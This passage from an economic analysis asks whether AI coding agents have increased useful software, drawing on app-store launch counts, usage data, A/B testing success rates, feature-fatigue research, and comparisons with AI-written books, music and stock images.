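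These are outsiders' estimates, and they differ. MacStories' *App Store Chaos* warns that Sensor Tower has no direct access to Apple's sales data, so it extrapolates from data it collects itself. That should affect download estimates more than counts of new apps, which anyone can see in the store. Still, The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike* cites Sensor Tower data that put growth in new apps in 2025 at 24% instead of 30%. *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025), from the rival firm Appfigures, also implies 24% growth, from 448,000 new apps in 2024 to 557,000 in 2025. It came out in early December, so its 2025 count may leave out the last few weeks of the year.

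The disagreement is larger for Android. According to Digital Today (2026), Appfigures found that launches in April 2026 were up 89% on Apple's store and 104% on the two main stores combined. Launches on Google Play must therefore have more than doubled, whereas Demirer and colleagues found only a modest recovery. Google removes many apps, so estimates may depend on how soon after launch someone counts them. I wouldn't put much weight on any estimate for Android.

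Even on Apple's store, the surge has returned the number of new apps to an old level. If the pace of the first half continued, 2026 would end with about 1.1 million new apps. Sensor Tower puts the previous peak at about 890,000 in 2016, and Birchtree's *2026 is on pace for more than 1 million new app* (2026) puts it at 1.1 million.

### Are developers faster, or are there more of them?

AI is the most likely cause of the rise on Apple's store. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) points out that growth picked up around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Utilities are now the second-largest category of new apps after games, and productivity apps are in the top five for the first time. But the timing could be misleading, because some developers may be publishing more to meet demand for apps with AI features, as Demirer and colleagues note, and not because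 apps take less work to build.

Much of the rise in new apps probably comes from people who weren't publishing apps before, so it doesn't show that each developer publishes more. New apps on Apple's store have at least doubled, while Demirer and colleagues estimate a 30% rise in releases among developers who were already publishing.

Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago, had never made a mobile app until last winter. He then spent five weeks building a news reader called InfoDrizzle by vibe coding, which means describing the software to an AI tool and letting it write the code. The app got 1,300 downloads and made him about $500. His next app, which turns photos into digital stamps, took about a week and got 20,000 downloads. TechSpot (2026) attributes most of the surge in new apps to people with little or no coding experience, but it doesn't count them, and Pérez isn't an example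 because he codes for a living.

The increase is smaller where publishing takes more than writing code. *Nearly half of the 19,000 games released on Steam this year* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that Steam had 19,112 new games in 2025. According to How To Market A Game, a blog for game developers, one would expect about 40,000 if AI-made games were swamping the store. A check of the release list, described on the blog, found no publishers putting out a new AI-generated game every day. A game also needs art, sound and many hours of play-testing, so faster coding may save a smaller share of the work than it does for a simple utility.

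Judge's flood of new software could also show up in Python packages, which are pieces of code that programmers publish for others to reuse. In March 2026, the research lab Answer.AI found no general rise in packages outside AI. But agents may reduce the need for packages, since a programmer can now ask for a small function instead of searching for someone else's.

### Use of the new apps

Demirer and colleagues also measured how much people used the new apps. They grouped apps by the month they first appeared, left out those from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, and added up each group's use over its first three months. They measured use by downloads for Android and Chrome, and by the number of ratings for iPhone apps, because Apple doesn't publish downloads.

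If the extra apps had found new users, each month's total should have risen along with the number of apps. The total stayed roughly level on Apple's and Google's stores between 2024 and 2025. It fell quickly on Chrome's, but it had already been falling before agents arrived.

A growing share of new apps reached hardly anyone. The share of iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. Android had a smaller increase in apps that failed to pass 100 downloads.

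Figures for all apps, old and new, look similar. Sensor Tower estimates that downloads from Apple's store grew by 3% in 2025 and by 2% in the first half of 2026, when the number of new apps doubled. Spending has grown faster. *App Store-Umsätze* (Schwarzenbach, 2026) reports that worldwide revenue from mobile apps other than games was 14.6% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. But generative AI apps, such as chatbots, were the main source of that growth, so it is poor evidence that people like the new utilities.

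### Did users gain anything?

Demirer and colleagues argue that users gained little from the new apps, and they consider three ways in which they could be wrong.

One is that the new apps included big hits. Level totals make this unlikely, because even a few extra hits would have raised them.

Another possibility is the "long tail", in which thousands of small apps each please a few people and together get a lot of use. Demirer and colleagues think flat rating totals rule this out too, but users may rate apps too rarely for the totals to show it. Suppose one month's new iPhone apps collect a million ratings, and AI then adds 20,000 small apps with three ratings each. The total rises by only 6%, which a slightly weaker month for hit apps would hide. If one user in a hundred leaves a rating, those small apps have six million users between them.

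The last possibility is that new apps match people's needs better. A runner might replace a general fitness app with a new one designed for trail running, and be happier while using apps no more than before. Demirer and colleagues argue that if many people did this, a larger share of new apps would reach ten ratings, but that share has fallen. They describe the matching explanation as "ruled out" in the body of their paper, but say in the introduction only that the evidence doesn't strongly support it.

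The introduction is more accurate, because the number of apps that find an audience can hold steady or rise even as their share falls. If 40,000 apps appear in a month and 21% of them reach ten ratings, 8,400 apps have found at least a small audience. If 60,000 appear and 14% reach ten ratings, the number is still 8,400. So if the number of new iPhone apps grows by more than half, more of them find an audience than before, even though the failure rate has risen from 79% to 86%. The Decoder reports growth of 60% in December 2025, which would increase the number that find an audience by about 7%. For Chrome extensions, growth of 19% would be enough to offset the fall in share, and the actual growth was probably larger.

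Ten ratings may also be harder to reach than it sounds. If one user in 200 leaves a rating, InfoDrizzle would get six or seven from its 1,300 downloads and count as a failure, even though some of its users may like it a great deal.

A good argument against this is that the monthly totals cover only new apps, so they should have gone up if many people had switched from established ones. Better matching would therefore have to come mainly from people who were going to try some new app anyway and now had more to choose from.

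Books are a useful comparison. Reimers and Waldfogel, whom Demirer and colleagues cite, found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. Readers still gained from the long tail of extra books. People can therefore be better off even when average quality falls, since nobody has to read the bad books.

Three months is also a short time for an app to find its users. A developer may need several rounds of complaints to make the app work well, and people may need time to hear about it. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this, and their data cover barely a year of apps from the coding-agent period. If slow discovery is the problem, apps from late 2025 should keep gaining users for longer than older apps did.

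Users have probably gained little so far from the extra mobile apps, at least relative to their number. That doesn't mean the same is true of all software written with AI. Demirer and colleagues' data don't cover software that companies buy or build for their own use. A private tool like the one Searls would otherwise never have built may not appear in any store, and many websites don't either. Store counts also exclude improvements to existing apps. If a company adds a PDF export button to an app with a million users, the number of new apps doesn't change, although far more people may benefit than from a typical new app.

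### Poor apps or crowded stores?

Demirer and colleagues suggest that use hasn't kept up with supply because the extra apps may be poor, or because they may be good but people never find them. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose 1,000 people each try one new budgeting app this month, and the number of new budgeting apps doubles from 10 to 20. The average number of users per new app falls from 100 to 50, whether the extra apps are poor or just hard to find.

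| Situation | New apps | Total users | Average users per app | Apps with 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Ten poor apps join, and nobody wants them | 20 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
| Ten good apps join, but the store promotes only ten of the 20 | 20 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |

The last two rows are identical. In both, total use is unchanged and half of the apps have no users.

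Each explanation is plausible. A developer who can build an app in a week instead of three months can publish it to find out whether anyone wants it, rather than having to judge that first, so the average new app is likely to be worse. TechSpot describes complaints about clones of established apps, and about new apps that don't work as advertised or put users' privacy at risk. But bad apps attract complaints at any time, and no count shows whether they make up a larger share of new apps than before.

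The App Store has space for more apps, but the first page of search results fits only a few, and users' time is limited. Phillip Shoemaker, who ran the store until 2016, says apps that somebody might use once aren't necessarily a problem, because the store, unlike a shop, doesn't have limited shelf space. But Aftermath, a games publication, argues that Steam players' free time and money haven't grown with the number of games. Nearly half of Steam's new games in 2025 got fewer than ten reviews, and 2,229 got none.

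Steam's figures are also inconclusive. *Is building games faster really better?*, a post on a forum for game developers, found that most of the increase in 2024 and 2025 was in "limited games", which Steam's owner, Valve, defines as games that haven't yet shown enough signs of real customers. A good game that nobody has found would get the same label as a bad one. The crowding also began before AI, and even then 79% of iPhone apps failed to get ten ratings.

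Data on how long people keep the apps they install would help more. If the new apps are poor, people who try them should delete them sooner than people deleted new apps in 2024, but if the stores are crowded, they should keep them about as long as before. The comparison would need care because an unknown app's first users are often the developer's friends, who may keep it out of loyalty.

Another approach is to follow developers who were publishing successful apps before 2025. If newcomers are mostly adding apps that nobody wants, these developers' latest apps should do about as well as their earlier ones. If good apps are crowding each other out, their latest apps should attract fewer users than their earlier ones did, especially in the categories where new apps have increased most, such as utilities.

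An experiment would be more convincing than either. Apple could take several thousand new apps with almost no users, pick half at random, and show those near the top of search results for a month. If people installed the promoted apps and were still using them weeks later, the main problem would be discovery, but if people ignored or soon deleted them, it would be the apps themselves. Google could run the same test on Google Play, but outside researchers would need the stores' help.

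## Why do more features not make more strong competitors?

Most new features do little or nothing for users, and writing code is only part of the work of taking customers from an established product. The best counterargument is that nobody can reliably predict which products people will want, so making software cheaper to build should produce more hits because more people will try. Evidence from the book market suggests that customers gain from the extra attempts, but only modestly.

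### Most features don't help

In an A/B test, an online company shows a feature to a random half of its visitors and compares the two halves to measure whether the feature helps. At Microsoft, only about a third of the ideas teams tested improved the measure they were meant to improve, according to *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009). Another third made no significant difference, and the rest made things worse.

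Kohavi and colleagues point out that Amazon commonly tested every new feature, and fewer than half succeeded there too. So the low success rates probably don't arise only because teams test the ideas they are least sure about. *Squoosh Bench* (2026) contains 318 more recent website tests from seven industries. The new version won 43% of them, the old version won 36%, and the others were inconclusive. These tests were selected, so 43% isn't a good estimate of how often changes succeed in general.

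Success is rarer in products that a company has already spent years improving, as Microsoft's *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* says of its search engine. Kohavi (2022) lists rates for several companies:

| Company | Ideas that succeed | Apparent successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 6% |
| Bing | 15% | 15% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26% |

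These figures are approximate because companies count successes differently, as Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) warn in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*. The last column is calculated from the second. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas and 100 of them help. A standard test detects 80% of the useful ideas, or 80, and wrongly counts 2.5% of the other 900, or about 22, as improvements. So 22% of the roughly 102 apparent successes are false.

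Real successes also tend to be small. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025) draws on tens of thousands of tests and estimates the typical effect at below 1%. It cites Airbnb's search team, which ran 250 experiments in a year and a half and raised the share of visitors who book by 6% in total. The average success added 0.3%, so about 20 successes would account for the whole gain.

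If a team works through its best ideas first, shipping more features adds even less. Suppose it ships 30 features a year and a third succeed, so 10 succeed. With AI, it ships nine more from further down its list, where only a tenth succeed, which adds an average of 0.9 successes. The team ships 30% more features but has only 9% more successes. If a third of the extra features do harm, as at Microsoft, the team has also added three that make the product worse, unless it tests and removes them.

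Harmful features can survive for a long time if nobody tests them. When Microsoft's Office website replaced a yes-or-no rating with five stars, it lost over 80% of its responses, and Microsoft took eight months to detect the problem and replace the new version.

The example may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the team knows which of its ideas are best. Kohavi, Crook and colleagues asked people to predict the results of eight tests, with three possible answers for each. More than 200 people responded, and they got an average of 2.3 right, compared with the 2.7 expected from random guessing. Those tests may have had unusually surprising results. But if a team's ranking is no better than chance, its nine extra features will succeed at the same rate as the first 30, and successes will rise by 30% too.

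With AI, teams can also build features that used to take too much work, but *Towards Continuous Compounding Effects and Agile Practices in Educational Experimentation* (2021) reports no strong correlation between the effort needed to code an idea and its value. One of Amazon's most valuable search features began with experiments that an intern coded, and it helped raise the company's revenue by 3%.

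A/B tests can also miss some of a feature's value. They usually last a few days to three months and measure how existing visitors behave. A PDF export button might hardly change the average visitor's behaviour but persuade a large accounting firm to sign up a year later.

### Feature fatigue

Features that work well on their own can still make a product worse together. In *Feature Fatigue*, Thompson, Hamilton and Rust (2005) found that people care more about what a product can do before they use it, and more about how easy it is to use afterwards. They therefore tend to choose products that are too complex for them. In one of the studies, participants were at first more inclined to choose a digital video player with 21 features than one with seven, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Which Features Increase Customer Retention?*

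Rust expected experienced users to cope better, but told Entrepreneur, "Feature fatigue hits experts as well as novices" (*Create a Product Your Customers Will Want*). The researchers ran the studies in a behavioural laboratory at the University of Maryland's business school (Smith School of Business, 2006). The participants were students using the gadgets of the time, so the effect may be weaker in modern software, which can hide rarely used features in a menu or let users ask an assistant for them.

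A company that adds features to look better in a comparison may therefore win the first sale and lose the customer later. In a model by Thompson and her co-authors, the best number of features falls as a company puts more weight on future sales. This should matter a lot for software sold by monthly subscription, because a frustrated customer can cancel.

One suggestion is for companies to offer a larger number of specialised products, each with fewer features. AI makes this cheaper, and a small company could use the same approach against a large one. An invoicing app for plumbers could leave out everything plumbers don't need, but its maker would still have to get plumbers to notice it, trust it and leave the app they already use.

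### Code is only one cost of competing

Suppose customers spend $10 million a year on invoicing apps. To stay in business, each company has to spend $400,000 a year, of which $100,000 goes on code and the rest on sales, support, security and so on. In a simple textbook model of competition, each of N companies earns S/N² before these costs, where S is customers' total spending. If F is the yearly cost of staying in business, new companies enter until the next one couldn't cover it:

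number of companies = √(S/F), rounded down

Here the number is √25, or five. If AI made code free, F would fall to $300,000 and the formula would give 5.8, so there would still be room for only five companies. A sixth could survive only if F fell below about $278,000. The numbers are invented, but they show why cheaper code might not lead to more competitors where code is a small part of the cost.

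Some other barriers are hard to overcome even with money. One is switching costs, which are what a customer has to spend to change products. If a business has ten people using an invoicing app at $20 a month each and a rival charges $15, switching would save $600 a year. But if moving the old invoices and retraining staff takes 40 hours at $50 an hour, the business would need more than three years to recover the $2,000. AI could lower this barrier, because an agent might move the invoices in an afternoon, but the staff would still have to learn the new app.

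Network effects make a product more useful as more people use it. A chat app with excellent features is of little use to someone whose colleagues all use a different one.

Established companies also have better ways to get a product in front of customers. When Microsoft launched its chat app Teams in 2017, it included the app in Office subscriptions that many companies already paid for. A start-up with an equally good app would have had to persuade those companies to pay for a second one.

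Trust matters most when a mistake would be expensive. A company choosing payroll software wants to know that the supplier will answer the phone when payments fail and will still exist in five years. Easier coding could make that trust harder to earn. A polished app used to be some evidence that its maker had invested a lot in it. If anyone can build one in a week, buyers may rely more on reputation, which new companies don't have.

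### When rivals spend more too

A growing market doesn't always make room for more companies, as the economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). When a market grows, spending on quality or advertising pays off more because it reaches more customers. If one company spends more, its rivals have to match it or lose sales.

In the invoicing example, suppose the market quadruples to $40 million. If each company's costs stay at $400,000, there is room for ten companies. But if competition pushes each company's costs to $1.6 million, there is still room for only five. Sutton tested his theory on 20 food and drink industries in six countries and found that a few large companies could keep dominating even very big markets where advertising was important.

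Cheaper code could have a similar effect even if the market doesn't grow. Established companies have the same AI tools as start-ups, so they can spend what they save on more features or advertising. A start-up that used to need two years to copy a leading app might now need six months, but the leading app will have improved in the meantime.

Large companies are also much better placed to find out which features work. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026). A small company couldn't learn much from that many tests even if AI wrote all the code, because it doesn't have enough users. The usual rule of thumb is:

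users needed for each version ≈ 16 × p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the share of users who currently click, buy or sign up, and d is the smallest change in p that the company wants to detect. In an example from Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 7.19% of visitors click. To detect a 2% improvement, to about 7.33%, a company needs over 520,000 users for each version. A start-up with 10,000 users for each version could reliably detect only improvements of about 14% or more, which are rare.

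Small tests can also mislead. A published experiment with 919 visits reported that rounding the corners of buttons raised clicks by 55%. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated it on three websites, each with about two million users or more. The estimated effects ranged from 0.16% to 0.73%, and none was statistically significant. A start-up that relied on tests with a few hundred visits could add many useless features and believe that they worked.

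Start-ups can work around this. A young product usually has bigger problems to fix, so its improvements may be large enough to detect. A founder with 50 customers can also call all of them.

### The case for more attempts

If nobody can predict which products will succeed, making it cheaper to try should lead to more successes. *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018) studied this in recorded music, where digital technology cut costs and the number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008.

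Suppose a record label has 30 songs waiting for release, three of which would become hits, but can afford to release only ten. If it could predict success perfectly, it would release all three hits, and lower costs that let it release the rest would add only 20 less popular songs. If it chose at random, it would release one hit on average, and releasing the rest would add the other two.

Real record labels are somewhere in between. Using sales data and a model of how well labels can predict success, Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated that listeners gained nearly 20 times as much from the tripling as they would have if success were perfectly predictable. They also note that new artists and independent labels made up a growing share of the best-selling music, so listeners found at least some of the good new songs.

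Software could work the same way. The failed predictions at Microsoft suggest that people are bad at judging features in advance, and Aguiar and Waldfogel cite failure rates of 40% to 90% for new products in many other industries. Many of the new apps may be attempts of this kind that took little effort to build, and a few could still be excellent.

But the argument holds only if the extra attempts have a reasonable chance of success. Digital technology made it cheaper to record and distribute songs, but people still wrote and performed them. AI also changes who makes a product and how much work they put into it, so the extra attempts may be worse than the earlier ones.

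### What happened to books

Books are a good test because AI now writes many of them. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) estimates that the number of new e-books on Amazon tripled, to over 300,000 a month by late 2025. According to FlowingData, Amazon said its own figures didn't show that much growth but declined to share them.

Reimers and Waldfogel ran samples of text from about 48,000 books through an AI detector, which found AI in more than half of the books released in 2025. Books with AI attracted about 61% fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month. Most of the gap arose because inexperienced and less popular authors were more likely to use AI. But the same author's books also did worse with AI than without it.

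Reimers and Waldfogel used a demand model to estimate how much readers gained from the extra books. They compared the value of all books released in a year with the value of only those without AI. The AI books raised readers' benefit by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The 2025 figure ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%, depending on how easily one book can replace another.

These estimates are uncertain. The first version of the paper, from January 2026, suggested that AI could eventually raise readers' benefit by a quarter to a half. The newest summary, titled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, calls the gain modest and gives no figure. The comparison also assumes that nobody would have written any of the AI books by hand. If some authors would have, the true gain is probably smaller.

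When more books appeared in a category, the 500th most popular book of the month tended to be better than before, but the top 200 showed no detectable improvement. If software followed the same pattern, users would have a wider choice of decent niche apps but the same number of outstanding ones.

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is less encouraging for producers. It tracked 14,419 self-published novels released since January 2023. By early 2026, the number of these books that sold in a quarter had grown about 19-fold, but their revenue only about ninefold. Both figures start from the handful of books released in early 2023, so they greatly exaggerate the growth of the whole market.

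A fairer comparison counts each book's sales only up to 90 days after release. On that measure, revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres between the 2023 books and the 2025 books. It fell in seven of eight when Chakrabarty and colleagues looked only at books without AI text, so weak AI books don't fully explain the drop. The losses were largest in the genres with the most AI, which suggests that AI books took some of the sales, though other changes in those genres could have contributed.

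Some AI books became serious competitors. Books with more than a quarter of their text from AI went from almost no sales in early 2023 to about 20% of sales in this sample by mid-2026. Eight of them, published under one author name, took in $1.7 million before Amazon's commission. This is consistent with the finding that the top 200 didn't improve, because an AI book can replace another book near the top without being better.

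AI had a stronger effect on a large marketplace for stock images. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that many sellers of AI images entered and their images displaced those made without AI, while the quality and variety of the images sold went up. Buyers of stock images have almost no switching costs, and the marketplace provides sellers with customers. New business software companies have neither advantage, so they should find it harder to enter their market.

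### Small companies and home-made software

A very small team can now occasionally build a valuable software company. Base44, which lets people create apps by describing them, was about six months old and had fewer than ten employees when Wix bought it for around $80 million in June 2025. Wix, which makes software for building websites, already had millions of customers. Base44 succeeded, but it became part of an established company instead of a lasting independent competitor. We also can't tell from one famous success how often small companies succeed, since few people hear about the failures.

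Customers can also compete with their suppliers by building their own software. Suppose a company pays $12,000 a year for a scheduling tool. With AI, one of its developers can build a replacement in 40 hours, which costs $4,000 at $100 an hour.

| Upkeep of the company's own tool | Cost in first year | Cost in each later year | Saving in each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours a month | $10,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
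| 10 hours a month | $16,000 | $12,000 | None |

Whether to replace existing software with a tool built in-house depends more on upkeep than on the cost of building it. Somebody has to fix the tool when it breaks, keep it secure and explain it to new staff. Replacement therefore makes the most sense for simple tools whose failure would do little harm, and the least sense for payroll or accounting.

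The best-known example is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In 2024 its chief executive said it was dropping software from Salesforce and Workday, two of the largest suppliers of business software. Many people concluded that AI had replaced these products, but he later explained that Klarna had not simply swapped them for a language model and still bought software from other suppliers.

Suppliers' sales to existing customers would be better evidence of how much business they have lost than the number of companies that have replaced at least one tool. A company might build its own scheduling tool and spend the savings on a bigger accounting package.

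### Investors' fears and lost customers

Shares in many software companies fell sharply in early February 2026 after Anthropic released add-ons that helped its Claude agent do legal and other office work. Investors worried that customers would use AI instead of buying specialised software, or would need fewer subscriptions.

A share price can fall a long way before a company loses a single customer, because it depends on profits that investors expect many years from now. In a standard formula:

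value of a company = next year's profit/(r − g)

Here r is the yearly return that investors require and g is the rate at which they expect profits to grow. If a company expects a profit of $100 million next year, r is 10%, and investors expect 5% growth, the company is worth $2 billion. If investors lower their growth expectation to 2%, its value falls by 37.5% to $1.25 billion, although it has the same customers and expects the same profit next year.

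The fall in share prices is therefore evidence of what investors feared, and they may turn out to be right. A better measure of whether customers are leaving is net revenue retention, which is what last year's customers spend this year divided by what they spent last year. If it drops from 105% to 95%, existing customers are leaving or spending less. Even then, AI-built competitors may not be the cause, since a customer that lays off a tenth of its staff also needs fewer subscriptions.

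Retention can also fall because the supplier has cut its prices. A customer that could plausibly build its own scheduling tool can ask for a discount instead. The threat of competition would then save the customer money without any new product.
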